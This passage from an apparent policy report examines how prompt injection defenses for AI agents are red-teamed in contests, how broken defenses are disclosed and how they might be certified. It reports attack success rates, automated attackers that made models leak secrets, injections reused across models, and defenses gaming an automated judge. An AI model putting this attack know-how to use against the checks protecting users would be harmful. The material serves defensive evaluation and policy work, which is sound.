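Surviving a contest therefore can't justify placing the same long-term trust in a model-dependent defense that people place in AES. A contest can still disprove a seller's claim and show how products compare at a particular date. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* makes this more modest case, describing contests as useful for showing what determined attackers can find, particularly against models that already resist known attacks, and for helping users compare the risks of different models.

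### A contest designed for defenses

Existing proposals and contests already include most of what such a contest would need. Unlike the AES competition, it would have no final winner. Brown and colleagues wanted their contest to continue indefinitely, and Dziemian and colleagues plan to use new scenarios and the latest models in each round of the Arena, with updates every quarter. A result from one round would lose value as soon as the next began, so organizers should state when each result expires.

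They should also re-test a defense whenever the model behind it changes. Replaying stored attacks is an easy way to start, and the ones that beat the strongest earlier entries are likely to be the most useful. Old attacks can stay effective for a long time. When Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed the LLMail-Inject attacks without adapting them, 22.8 percent succeeded against GPT-5 and 32 percent against Meta's SecAlign. On earlier benchmarks for agents, less than 5 percent of attacks had succeeded against either model.

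Each replay needs several runs, because Dziemian and colleagues found that many attacks that had succeeded against a model failed when repeated against the same model. They had run each attack only once per model, and recommend repeated runs in future. A defense that withstands the replays has only passed a static test, so it should then face new attacks.

Some of those attacks could come from AI systems working alongside people. Ma and colleagues gave their automated attacker the same budget against each of ten defenses, and a contest could require a similarly uniform test of every entrant. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, a more persistent program got Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 to leak all their secrets within ten rounds, even with their default safety settings on. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took longer but also leaked all of its secrets.

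Attacks that people discover can make such programs stronger. Abdelnabi and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write 500 new injections based on the kinds of attack that worked in their contest. Without any revision, 18 percent of them succeeded against GPT-5.4-mini and 2 percent against GPT-5.2. Organizers would also need software that can run many defenses on the same tasks, such as the PIArena platform from Geng and colleagues.

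Contestants should know which defense they are attacking and how it works. Both Gray Swan contests hid the names of the models. In the Arena this helped spread attention evenly, but contestants knew less than attackers are assumed to know under Kerckhoffs's principle. The scoring should also give most weight to the worst result for each kind of harm, so that a defense can't win on its average score, as the NIPS winner did. Every entry should first pass a usefulness test like the one that removed 28 of the 72 defenses at SaTML.

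Prizes for breaking defenses would keep people looking after the initial excitement fades. The plan by Brown and colleagues pays only for beating a defense that no one has beaten before, and teams that beat it in the same week share the award. Before paying the large prize to a defender, the organizers would re-check every failed attack. LLMail-Inject adds a useful step between rounds, in which defenders repair their systems and contestants attack the new versions. In its second phase, LLMail-Inject's organizers also blocked close copies of earlier attacks, which pushed contestants to find new ones.

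### The case against

Prize rules influence which models contestants attack. Gray Swan's 2025 prizes rewarded first breaks, the total number of successful breaks, and the speed of breaking. Under such rules, a contestant may earn more by reusing an attack on weak models than by spending a week on a strong one. Contestants would then test the strongest models too little, which would partly explain those models' low attack success rates. LLMail-Inject reduced this problem by paying more for harder levels. In the Arena, most models attracted 130 to 160 participants each, and Dziemian and colleagues found no clear link between the number of attackers and a model's success rate. The problem therefore seems manageable, but organizers need to publish how much effort each entry received.

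Designers may also tune their entries to the contest. All three winning defenses at SaTML planted false secrets to mislead attackers. That was a sensible way to protect a short secret in a game, but it would not stop an email assistant from forwarding tax documents. The NIPS winner trained its defense on images altered by known attack methods. Brown and colleagues predicted that many entries in their own warm-up round, which used three fixed attacks, would fit those attacks without resisting others.

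Entrants can also exploit automatic grading. Rando and colleagues point out that a defense could use the same language model as the contest's judge and reject every answer that the model classifies as harmful. The defense would get a perfect score by definition, even if it missed attacks that the judge also fails to recognize. Organizers can limit this with secret scenarios and human checks, though both add to the cost of the contest.

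Cost is the hardest objection to answer. The NIPS organizers used 100 cloud machines for the final evaluation, and having people test agents also requires prize money and judges. Brown and colleagues did not expect to be able to afford prizes for attacking every eligible defense, so they planned to have a review board choose among them, favoring work accepted by peer-reviewed venues. A small company with an unfamiliar design might never get enough attackers to learn whether the design works.

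Large AI companies can pay for that attention, and they have sponsored most of the recent contests. Anthropic proposed the Arena and advised on its design, and an Anthropic model came first. Nothing in the published results suggests favoritism. Contestants did not know which model they were attacking, and the British and American government institutes commented on the scoring. In LLMail-Inject, Microsoft's own detector was the weakest. But sponsors can influence what a contest tests, and the Arena left out the added filters that smaller security companies sell. NIST had no entry of its own in the AES competition. A contest for prompt injection defenses would also need an organizer with no entry, and with enough money to test designs whose makers can't pay.

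## What to disclose when a defense is broken, to whom and when

The contests' organizers collected thousands of working attacks, and someone had to decide who could see them. Under full disclosure, whoever finds a flaw immediately publishes all the details, whether or not a fix exists. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder first tells those who can fix the flaw and publishes after an agreed time. Withholding means keeping some or all of the details private, with no set release date.

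Someone who breaks a defense can immediately publish that it failed and how often, since this mostly helps buyers. They can hold back the text of a working attack because it helps criminals, though developers need it too. How long to hold it back depends on whether people use the defense and whether anyone can repair it.

### Defenses that exist only in papers

If nobody uses a defense, publishing an attack on it puts no one at direct risk and may stop people from adopting it. In their ethics statement, Nasr and colleagues concede that others could misuse their automated attack, but write that "not publishing these results would be more dangerous." They argue that without capable public tests, companies would deploy defenses that only look robust, and real attackers might be the first to discover the weaknesses. They described their methods and printed sample injections, several of which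 they cut short.

This argument is strongest for academic prototypes. One of the twelve defenses, Google's Model Armor, was a commercial product, so publishing an attack on it was riskier. But the attacks were careful applications of existing ideas, so a skilled criminal would have learned little from them. The benefit of publishing is harder to measure. Several developers ran adaptive tests in 2026, as Nasr and colleagues had urged, but some might have done so anyway.

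Developers should still hear about a break before the public does, because they may spot a mistake in the attack. A recent case from cryptography shows how small a burden this is. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed signature scheme that no production system used. According to the newsletter qtonicquantum, the company had told HAWK's designers in June and agreed the release with them. The designers, who had already had weeks to check the mathematics, withdrew HAWK from NIST's selection process about 17 hours after the attack became public.

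### Defenses in products that people use

Once customers depend on a product, full disclosure gives criminals a working attack before the maker can respond. Coordinated disclosure is the usual answer, and Aim Security used it for EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Aim told Microsoft in January 2025 and published its findings in June. Gruss, Aim's cofounder, told Goldman that five months was long for such a repair. This type of flaw was new, so it took time to reach the right teams at Microsoft and explain it to them. Microsoft tried a fix in April but found related problems in May, and Aim waited to publish until the company had dealt with those too.

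Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. It also gave the flaw a number, CVE-2025-32711, in the public catalogue that security teams use to track known vulnerabilities. This left a record that others could use after the flaw was fixed. Abdelnabi and colleagues cite it to explain why they built their contest, LLMail-Inject, around email.

The record can also make readers think they are safer than they are. A catalogue entry normally describes a flaw in a particular product, which the maker closes with a fix. Here Microsoft closed one route into Copilot, but the model still handled trusted and untrusted text together, which Gruss identified as the cause. A notice about an injection should therefore specify whether the maker blocked one attack, a group of similar attacks, or the harmful action itself.

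While a fix is pending, customers also go on using the product without knowing that it is vulnerable, so security researchers often set a deadline. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days. EchoLeak took considerably longer to fix, and a strict deadline would have exposed customers while Microsoft was still working on the second round of problems. But a maker with no deadline has little reason to hurry. One compromise is to tell customers at the deadline that a serious flaw exists and which feature to switch off, but keep the attack private until the fix is ready.

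Downloadable models need a different arrangement. A company can update a hosted assistant for every customer at once, but it can't recall copies of a model that people run on their own machines. Some of those people will never install the new version, so disclosure would never happen if it had to wait until every copy was safe.

Companies encourage private reports with bounties, but the terms determine which flaws they hear about. Google's AI bounty program, opened in October 2025, offered up to $20,000, before bonuses, for the most serious flaws. One of its examples was an injection that makes an assistant summarize somebody's email and send the summary to the attacker. The program did not pay for making a model say something it shouldn't, so a researcher who made the same assistant write a misleading summary would probably have earned nothing. Anthropic's May 2025 bounty, worth up to $25,000,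 covered jailbreaks, not injections. A researcher who finds a flaw outside the terms has less reason to report it and may lack legal protection.

Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) argue in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* that companies should accept reports about a broad range of flaws and offer researchers a safe harbor, meaning a promise not to take legal action against people who follow agreed rules. They also propose a standard report form to help companies reproduce a flaw and judge its urgency. For prompt injection, such a form would need the model version and the number of attempts, since an attack that worked once may fail when the company tries it.

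### Weaknesses shared by many models

Coordinated disclosure assumes that the finder knows whom to tell and that whoever is told can fix the flaw. Neither is certain when the same attack works on models from many companies. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, many attacks that beat one model also beat others. Attacks can also work outside the setting they were written for. Abdelnabi and colleagues adapted attacks from their email contest to other agents, and these succeeded 37 percent of the time on a simple coding agent and 28 to 45 percent on file-management tasks.

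If someone who breaks a defense tells only one company, its competitors' customers stay exposed. Telling twenty companies makes a leak more likely, and the slowest company may delay publication for everyone. Longpre and colleagues therefore propose shared infrastructure that would pass a report to everyone affected.

The Arena's organizers did this on a small scale, as Dziemian and colleagues report. Each participating company received all the attacks on its own models and on models with downloadable weights. The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI, its American counterpart, received everything. The public received the test software without most of the attacks, plus 95 attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen model and failed against every closed model in the test.

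Those 95 make up about 3.5 percent of the organizers' collection of 2,679 successful attacks. They are the safest to publish but also among the least useful for testing a strong model, because all the closed models already resist them. A university or a small security company outside the partnership therefore gets much weaker material than a large AI company does. The organizers partly make up for this by offering to run the full collection on request, so a small company can learn how its defense performs without holding the attacks.

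LLMail-Inject's organizers released far more: the contest software, details of the defenses, and all 208,095 distinct prompts, with labels showing which steps of each attack had worked. Abdelnabi and colleagues contrast this with two other indirect injection contests, one that kept its data private and one that released only the data its organizers considered lower in quality. LLMail-Inject's organizers also named award winners as coauthors, giving them public credit as well as prize money.

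The two contests faced different risks, which may partly justify their different approaches to disclosure. LLMail-Inject ran on a simulated mailbox with two fairly weak models, while the Arena's attacks had beaten the leading models of the time. But releasing the LLMail-Inject attacks still carried some risk, since more than a fifth of them later worked on GPT-5. The organizers accepted that risk so that anyone could study the collection.

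For a shared weakness, it seems reasonable to publish the failure rates at once and give the attacks to every affected maker and at least one government institute. The finder should also arrange for outsiders to test against the attacks. Government institutes are useful because they can hold data from competing companies without those companies having to trust each other. These disclosures give operators enough information to decide what to let their agents do, though they don't repair the weakness.

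### How published attacks wear out

Publishing attacks helps developers in the short run. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest training detectors on about 29,000 of their prompts and testing them on a harder group of about 3,000 that got past the defenses. But developers could train on both groups, and model makers could include them by accident when collecting training text from the web. In either case, the collection would lose much of its value as a test.

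This may be why Meta's SecAlign did so much worse on LLMail-Inject's attacks than on older benchmarks. Abdelnabi and colleagues attribute the gap to defenses being fitted to the narrow range of attacks in existing tests. The new attacks may also have been harder, since people wrote them to beat working defenses. Either way, a buyer has reason to distrust the older results.

The contest's organizers built the second phase's filter for repeated attacks from first-phase data, so replaying the first-phase attacks would have been a poor test of it.

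Dziemian and colleagues expect any fixed set of attacks to become obsolete quickly, which is one reason they hold new rounds. Organizers can slow this by keeping some attacks private and publishing them only when replacements are ready. Outsiders can't check private attacks for duplicates or grading errors, but an independent group with access to the whole set could. Sellers can state when they last collected training data and which public attacks they trained on, so that buyers know which test results to discount.

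### What defenders should publish

Nasr and colleagues ask developers of defenses to release their code, preferably in a simple version that a person can probe by hand. Without a working copy, a tester has to rebuild the defense and may then face the objection that the rebuilt version was wrong.

Developers should also publish the tests their defense failed. If they tried eight attacks and one succeeded 30 percent of the time, a buyer needs to know about that one more than the other seven. Earlier versions that broke are also informative because they show which parts of the design matter. When an outsider breaks the finished defense, its developers should add the result to their own paper and product page. Otherwise, someone who finds only the original paper will see a near-zero failure rate that no longer holds.

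There is a serious case for keeping the design secret. Unlike a cipher, a detector has no key to protect it once its design is public. Anyone with a copy can test a million injections offline, see each score, and send only one that passes. An attacker without a copy has to experiment on the live product, where the company may notice the failed attempts and close the account. Attacks on MELON also succeeded 19 percentage points less often when the attacker knew nothing about the defense. A company protecting millions of mailboxes might reasonably want that reduction.

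By Kerckhoffs's principle, a defense should not depend on keeping its design secret, because the design won't stay secret for long and one leak weakens the defense for every customer. MELON failed 76 percent of the time even with its design secret, so secrecy alone would not have made it reliable. Secrecy may even hold back honest testers more than criminals, since honest testers obey the terms of service.

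However, the principle allows small secrets that are easy to replace. LLMail-Inject's organizers hid the exact names of the tools and the markers around untrusted text, and added random characters to both. A company could change such values for every customer, or even every session, with almost no effort. It could also keep its logs and alarm thresholds private as an additional obstacle. But it shouldn't advertise a success rate that depends on attackers not knowing the design. If a seller refuses to publish the design, the figures it quotes should come from testers who had full access to the design.

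### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI faced a much harder decision in late 2026. On December 2, three US government bodies, including the NSA, announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA still told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption.

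Three days later, the two companies confirmed the discoveries in a joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) published on its website. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They did not name any algorithm, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They also restricted access to the findings and began adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop similar attacks.

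This protected systems that can't change quickly. Both companies plan to move their own systems to the post-quantum standards in the first half of 2027. Many others will take longer. ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) reports that American and British authorities aim to finish the upgrade by the start of 2031. If the method is practical, or others could make it so, publishing it now could expose some systems for four years. The companies still gave operators something useful to do by stating that the post-quantum standards rely on different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses.

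Outsiders had to take nearly all of this on trust. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, points out that neither the companies nor the government revealed whether the discoveries merely weaken some mathematical assumptions or break the algorithms completely. Without the dates, outsiders could not judge whether the companies had reported the weaknesses as promptly as they said. The best outside support came from Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who called the discovery "new" and "valid" and agreed that it posed no immediate threat (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). But the NSA had briefed the centre, so the centre was vouching for what it had learned from another government agency. Independent cryptographers could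 not examine the result in public.

They looked for clues in the government's advice. The NSA had told operators to search their systems for algorithms outside its approved lists, including most elliptic curves, which computers use to agree on keys and sign messages. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, inferred that somebody had weakened elliptic-curve systems, though almost certainly not enough to expose systems in use. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the cryptography library for the programming language Go, narrowed the guess to curves of about 256 bits and noted that the NSA had not singled out RSA, another widely used method. Schneier later added that a reliable source had told him one such curve, P-256, was broken, which to cryptographers means weaker than expected.

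Others read the signs differently. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had been briefed, and that he advised people to assume both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advisories. The companies had kept the method secret, but neither they nor the government had stopped people from guessing at the target. Advice specific enough to act on will usually reveal something about the flaw. But vaguer advice can leave operators unable to decide which system to replace first, because they don't know which algorithm is weak.

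Soghoian was the sharpest critic of the secrecy. He objected that NIST, which sets the civilian standards, had published only a short statement with no technical details. He also objected that the experts who knew more had, as he understood it, promised to stay silent. He feared that organizations would panic and rush an upgrade that could take down important systems. He wanted the government to brief cryptographers and let them speak, and he wanted NIST, not the NSA, to speak for the government.

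Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner for work on the foundations of cryptography, was more sympathetic. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports careful disclosure when people need time to assess a discovery and protect their systems. But she separates caution in publishing from slowing the research itself, which she opposes because adversaries could make the same discoveries. (She also cofounded a company that sells encryption products.)

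The dispute over research became more pressing within days. Soghoian cites a Reuters report that the NSA had already shut down the companies' AI research on cryptography and proposed rules for any future work, including a "first look" at findings. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* also mentions possible security clearances for researchers and limits on what commercial users can do. Schneier expected a halt to help for only a few months, until freely available models caught up. The proposed rules show that a finder who tells a government first may lose some control over what happens next. The choice of agency also matters, because the NSA's work includes breaking codes and it might want to keep a weakness for its own use.

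A second discovery from the same weeks was disclosed more openly. Anthropic shared results about lattice cryptography, the basis of several post-quantum standards, with several outside experts on November 16 and published them on November 30. The same day, the experts released their *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) as the new Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). They concluded that the attack needed vastly more computation than earlier attacks against the current standards, and recommended continuing the transition to post-quantum cryptography. They also expected the attack to improve and advised users to choose the highest security level they could.

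Even two weeks of confidentiality produced rumors. *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) reported on November 29 that the group had launched amid online speculation, with no public evidence of a practical break. Knodel (2026) observes in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that the group's appearance itself fed the speculation, but she still thinks everyone should have waited for the disclosure. The group's assessment gave the public a reason to calm down that the later joint statement could not, because independent experts had read the work and anyone could check their reasoning. Anthropic could safely be open here because nobody could use the attack. It would not have been safe to assume the same about weaknesses in cryptography already protecting the internet.

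### Whether the same reasoning fits prompt injection

Withholding the December findings makes sense largely because users can move to the new standards. The findings become less dangerous as systems move, and the companies can publish them once most have. No such replacement is ready for prompt injection, so a company that withholds an attack until models can reliably separate instructions from data may never release it.

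Operators of AI agents can protect themselves in other ways, such as removing a tool, requiring approval before a payment, or applying a fixed rule to outgoing messages. To decide whether to take these steps, they need to know that a defense fails, how often, and what the attacker can achieve, but they don't need the attack text. Hiding the failure would therefore protect very few people and leave buyers relying on a claim that the defense's maker knows is false.

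Withholding an attack also delays its misuse less when others can easily find it. The cryptographic weaknesses had gone publicly unreported for years, and it took unreleased models to find them. But hundreds of people with no special access found injections against leading agents in a few weeks of contests in 2025. Attacks on the strongest models of late 2026 have become harder to find, and the best results came from a team of AI agents running on a very capable model. This strengthens the case for keeping such an attacking program private, at least until ordinary criminals can build one. That may take only months, if Schneier's estimate for cryptography applies here too.

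A withheld claim about prompt injection may become impossible to check if nobody checks it promptly, because an attack may stop working when a company updates its model, whereas a mathematical result stays true. In another respect the claim is easier to check, because an outside tester can run a secret attack on a product and count the successes without publishing how it works. Anthropic and OpenAI could not offer the public such a simple demonstration without revealing which algorithm was weak. A company that reports an injection against its own agent has no similar excuse for avoiding an outside witness.

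Anyone who withholds an attack they found should also decide in advance when to release it. For a hosted product, they could publish soon after the maker confirms a fix, or issue a warning without the attack text if the maker misses the deadline. For a weakness shared by many models, they could review the decision every few months and publish once freely available tools can find the same attack, because by then withholding it mainly keeps it from defenders.

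## Who should certify a defense, and what a certificate could say

Buyers who rely on outside testers have to decide which ones to believe and find out what they checked. Sellers use words such as "validated", "audited" and "certified" loosely, and the evidence behind these claims varies widely.

In peer review, a few researchers read a paper and judge whether its methods support its conclusions. They rarely run the code, and all thirteen image defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke had passed peer review. A developer's own report, such as a system card, comes from people who know the product well but also want to sell it.

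In an independent test, someone other than the developer attacks the defense. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI companies, distinguishes assessors who apply their own methods from those who only check whether the developer's tests were sound. An assessor who only checks the developer's tests could correctly report that the developer ran a static test without mistakes, even though the defense might fail against the first attacker who adapts to it.

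An audit of procedures examines how a company works. The British standards body BSI, for example, audits the governance, policies, processes and operational controls of companies that want AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents. Such an auditor can establish that a company tests its agent every three months and has someone responsible for fixing what the testers find, without learning whether the agent resists attacks.

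Certification is a formal statement, by a body other than the maker, that a product met a stated requirement. It can be based on a test, an audit or both, and it can't be more useful than the requirement.

### How cryptography divides the work

NIST's public competitions settle which cipher to use before any laboratory examines a product. Under FIPS 140, the US government's standard for encryption products, the seller pays an accredited laboratory to examine the cryptographic module, which encrypts data and handles keys. AES has exactly one correct output for a given key and block of data, so the laboratory can feed the module test inputs and compare its outputs with the known answers. It also checks how the module creates, stores and erases keys. A program run by NIST and its Canadian counterpart then reviews the laboratory's report and issues a certificate for that version of the module.

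Cryptanalysts have tried for decades to break AES and failed, so the laboratory only has to confirm that the product contains it. Nobody at the laboratory needs to know how to break the cipher.

Even so, a FIPS 140 certificate covers less than many buyers assume. Around the start of 2010, the German security firm SySS showed how to open encrypted, FIPS 140-certified USB drives from Kingston, SanDisk and Verbatim without the password. The encryption was sound, but software on the user's computer checked the password and then sent the drive an unlocking signal that was the same for every password, so an attacker could just send the signal. NIST's first assessment was that the flaw lay in this software, outside the module it had certified.

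No competition or standards body has selected a detector, a training method or a form of prompting that has withstood years of prompt injection attacks, so laboratories have no agreed defense to check products against. A laboratory could confirm that a company had installed Spotlighting exactly as its inventors describe, but the search program that Nasr and colleagues used would still get past it.

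Action-level defenses are easier for a laboratory to test because their fixed rules are predictable. Testers could prepare a set of tool calls with known correct decisions, and check in the code that no call bypasses the rules. Laboratories could start certifying now that the code enforces the rules. But such a certificate would not cover whether the rules were well chosen, just as the USB drives' certificates did not cover the unlocking signal.

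### What earlier certificates achieved

Common Criteria is an international scheme in which laboratories evaluate products, from smart cards to operating systems, against a written list of security claims. In 2002 Microsoft obtained a certificate for Windows 2000 at Evaluation Assurance Level 4 out of 7. The level indicates how thoroughly the evaluators examined the product, not how strong an attacker it can resist. They evaluated Windows 2000 against requirements written for well-managed users who meant no harm, which covered only accidental or casual attempts to breach its security. In August 2003 the Blaster worm spread across the internet through a flaw in Windows 2000 and Windows XP. The certificate had been accurate, but a buyer who saw only the number 4 would have expected more protection than the requirements covered.

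A Common Criteria certificate also applies to only one exact version of a product. Installing a security update can take the product outside its certified configuration, so a customer may have to choose between keeping that configuration and installing the update. This would happen constantly with AI products, because companies change their models and instructions far more often than Microsoft changed Windows.

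The scheme's method of rating attacks is worth copying. Evaluators rate each attack by how long it takes, how much expertise and equipment it needs, and how much knowledge of the product and access to it the attacker must have. They add up the ratings to determine how capable an attacker the product can withstand. Evaluators could rate prompt injection attacks similarly, by the number of queries, the strength of the attacking model, and the attacker's knowledge of the defense and the user's task. But Common Criteria laboratories have had decades to calibrate their scores, and nobody has yet calibrated scores for prompt injection.

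Antivirus testing is a closer precedent, since antivirus products also have to recognize attacks that keep changing. For many years a product could earn the VB100 award from the magazine *Virus Bulletin* by detecting every item on a list of malware known to be in circulation, with no false alarms on clean files. This was a useful minimum, and it penalized products that blocked everything. But vendors knew which list the testers would use, and a criminal could buy a certified product and adjust new malware until it got through. Laboratories later added tests with fresh malware from the internet and repeated them every few months.

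Even frequent tests can mislead if the seller supplies the product. In 2015 three leading laboratories revoked that year's awards to the Chinese company Qihoo 360 after it had submitted versions that used a detection engine from another company, Bitdefender, while most of its customers had versions that relied on Qihoo's own. A certifier of prompt injection defenses should therefore obtain the product through an ordinary customer account, and use the privileged access the company gives it only to learn how the defense works.

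### What today's standards require

The US government's most relevant document is a draft of NIST Special Publication 2400-102, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026). NIST published it on November 9, 2026, and is accepting comments until December 18. The draft classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and describes ways to mitigate them. NIST (2026) says it focuses on attacks on agents and is meant to inform later standards. A shared vocabulary would help laboratories describe attackers consistently, but they could not use a taxonomy of attacks and mitigations alone to pass or fail a product.

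The draft refers to "SI systems" because an executive order of September 2026 directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). CAISI has therefore become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It helps industry develop voluntary standards and evaluates models under voluntary agreements with their developers, but its listed tasks do not include certifying products.

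In February 2026 the center launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists three aims: to support industry-led standards, open-source protocols for agents, and research on agents' security and identity. The initiative could produce a testing standard, but it does not itself require any test.

The other documents require more, and the table compares their requirements. A requirement counts as adaptive in the table only if the tester must know the defense or revise the attacks after seeing the responses.

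| Document | Status | Testing | Must it be adaptive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST draft SP 2400-102 | Draft taxonomy | Sets no test for products | No |
| NIST AI Agent Standards Initiative | Program of work | Sets no test for products | No |
| OWASP verification standard | Voluntary checklist | Includes a chapter on adversarial robustness | Its three levels don't specify this |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | European standard | Required before release | Not mentioned |
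| AIUC-1 | Private certificate | At least every three months | Not mentioned |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Law for high-risk systems | Resilience required, method left open | Not mentioned |

OWASP's checklist is the AI Security Verification Standard, now in version 1.0. LRQA, a firm that sells assurance services, counts 12 chapters, whose topics include input validation and agent security. OWASP assigns each requirement to one of three levels, from basic controls for every AI system to deeper assurance for more sensitive ones. A team can use the list to find checks it has missed. But when a seller claims to meet Level 2, the buyer still doesn't know how many attempts the attackers made or whether they knew the defense.

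The European standard, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), requires developers to test every system for security before releasing it. It only recommends ("should" rather than "shall") that they use independent testers, and that they treat a major update as a new version and test it again. It also requires them to design systems that withstand adversarial attacks, but doesn't specify how strong an attack. A company could meet the testing requirement by running AgentDojo's static attacks in-house and recording the results.

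ETSI has at least recognized that certificates for AI go out of date. When it introduced a separate specification in January 2026, it argued that "traditional point-in-time audits are no longer sufficient" for systems that keep changing. ETSI (2026) proposes ongoing automated checks instead. These can quickly detect that a model has changed or that an old attack has started working again, but they will find new attacks only if the attacker behind them is good.

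Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be accurate, robust and secure. An ordinary email assistant usually wouldn't count as high-risk. Synack's *The EU AI Act Is Not Just a Compliance Deadline* argues that companies need adversarial testing to show that they comply. This is a sensible reading, though Synack sells such testing and Article 15 doesn't specify a method. For most high-risk uses, the provider assesses its own compliance. The Act does explicitly require adversarial testing for the most capable general-purpose models, but the purpose is to find large-scale risks, and a developer could meet this requirement without adaptively attacking any particular defense.

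### The AIUC-1 certificate

AIUC-1, a certification from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), comes closest to what a buyer of an AI agent might want. AIUC is a startup that also sells insurance for AI agents. It describes the certification process in its *Response to Consultation*, a July 2026 submission to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators. Outside auditors accredited by AIUC examine a company's controls, and AIUC runs recurring technical tests, then reviews the material and issues the certificate.

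B001, the requirement on adversarial robustness, calls for testing at least every quarter, including attempts at prompt injection and simulated malicious tool calls. That is more than ETSI demands. A separate requirement has outside experts test the agent's tool calls every quarter. But B001 doesn't set a minimum budget for the testers or require them to know the defense, and it doesn't specify an attack success rate above which an agent fails. AIUC can refuse a certificate after seeing bad results, but a buyer can't tell from B001 how bad they would have to be.

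B001 in the July 2026 release of AIUC-1 cites NIST's 2023 taxonomy as an example of how to list attacks, although Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues had updated that taxonomy in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025). Testers are free to use a newer list, but the outdated example shows how easily a written standard falls behind in a field where one year's attacks are a poor guide to the next year's.

Under another requirement, B003, companies must limit what they publish about a system's design, configuration and performance metrics. AIUC wants to deny attackers useful information. But if the rule were applied to attack success rates, buyers would not see the figures they most need. AIUC could resolve this by exempting test results from B003 and giving its testers the full design.

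The Cloud Security Alliance lets certified companies show an AIUC-1 trustmark in its public registry of suppliers. The mark makes these companies easy to find, but it reduces months of testing to a yes or no. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser points out that the vendor decides which agent to certify, because AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent". He advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results, since the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

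AIUC acknowledges some of these limits in its submission. It says that certification shouldn't imply a guarantee of safety, and that a supplier's certificate doesn't show that a bank has configured the supplier's agent properly. It also lists changes that should prompt a new assessment of an agent, including a different model version, new tools, wider permissions and a change in the threats the agent faces. A certificate that lapsed automatically after any of these changes would be much more informative than one that ran for a year.

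### Who could do the testing

A good certifier needs the skill to mount strong attacks, enough access to learn how the defense works, independence from whoever profits from the result, and enough speed to finish before the product changes. None of the likely candidates has all four. The table gives a rough assessment.

| Candidate | Skill | Access | Independence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers and peer reviewers | High, but reviewers seldom run attacks | Published code, or outputs of a hosted product | Depends on their employer | Months |
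| AI companies | Very high | Full for their own models | None for their own models | Days or weeks |
| Security vendors | Varies widely | Full for their own products | Low, since they sell defenses or tests | Weeks |
| Contest operators | High, thanks to many contestants | Usually outputs only | Sponsors' models are under test | Weeks, then months of analysis |
| Government institutes | High | By voluntary agreement | Nothing to sell, but political aims | Weeks or months |
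| Accredited laboratories | Strong on procedure, unproven on adaptive attacks | By contract | The seller pays them | Months |
| Insurers | Depends on whom they hire | By contract | They pay for failures but also sell policies | Can re-test before each renewal |

The best attackers often work for companies with a stake in the outcome. Nasr and colleagues, who ran the field's best-known re-tests, include employees of companies that sell models. Those companies could gain if buyers lost faith in the filters that smaller firms sell to protect the models. The results show little sign of bias, since the team also broke Google's own model and detector. But the paper is persuasive because others can check the attacks it describes, and a certificate without those descriptions would deserve less trust, even from the same people.

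AI companies can also test one another. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published results from tests of each other's models. A competitor has an incentive to look hard for failures, which a developer's own staff may lack. It also has an incentive to exaggerate them, so an outsider would need to check the successful attacks and how the competitor chose them.

Contest operators depend on AI companies for sponsorship and for models to attack, so an operator that offended its largest sponsors could lose funding for the next round. Volunteer groups have similar ties. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced new sponsors, including the security companies F5 and WitnessAI, along with its new Agent Control Standard. These sponsors' employees know the subject well, but the companies would benefit from a standard that called for the kind of product they sell.

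Government institutes don't sell defenses, but CAISSI's job also includes ensuring American "dominance" of international standards and opposing foreign regulation it considers burdensome. When it was still called CAISI, it reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were easier to hijack than leading American ones. That may well be right. Kurakin and colleagues later found three Chinese models highly vulnerable, although these researchers work for Google. A buyer in a third country would reasonably want the opinion of someone with no stake in the competition between the US and China.

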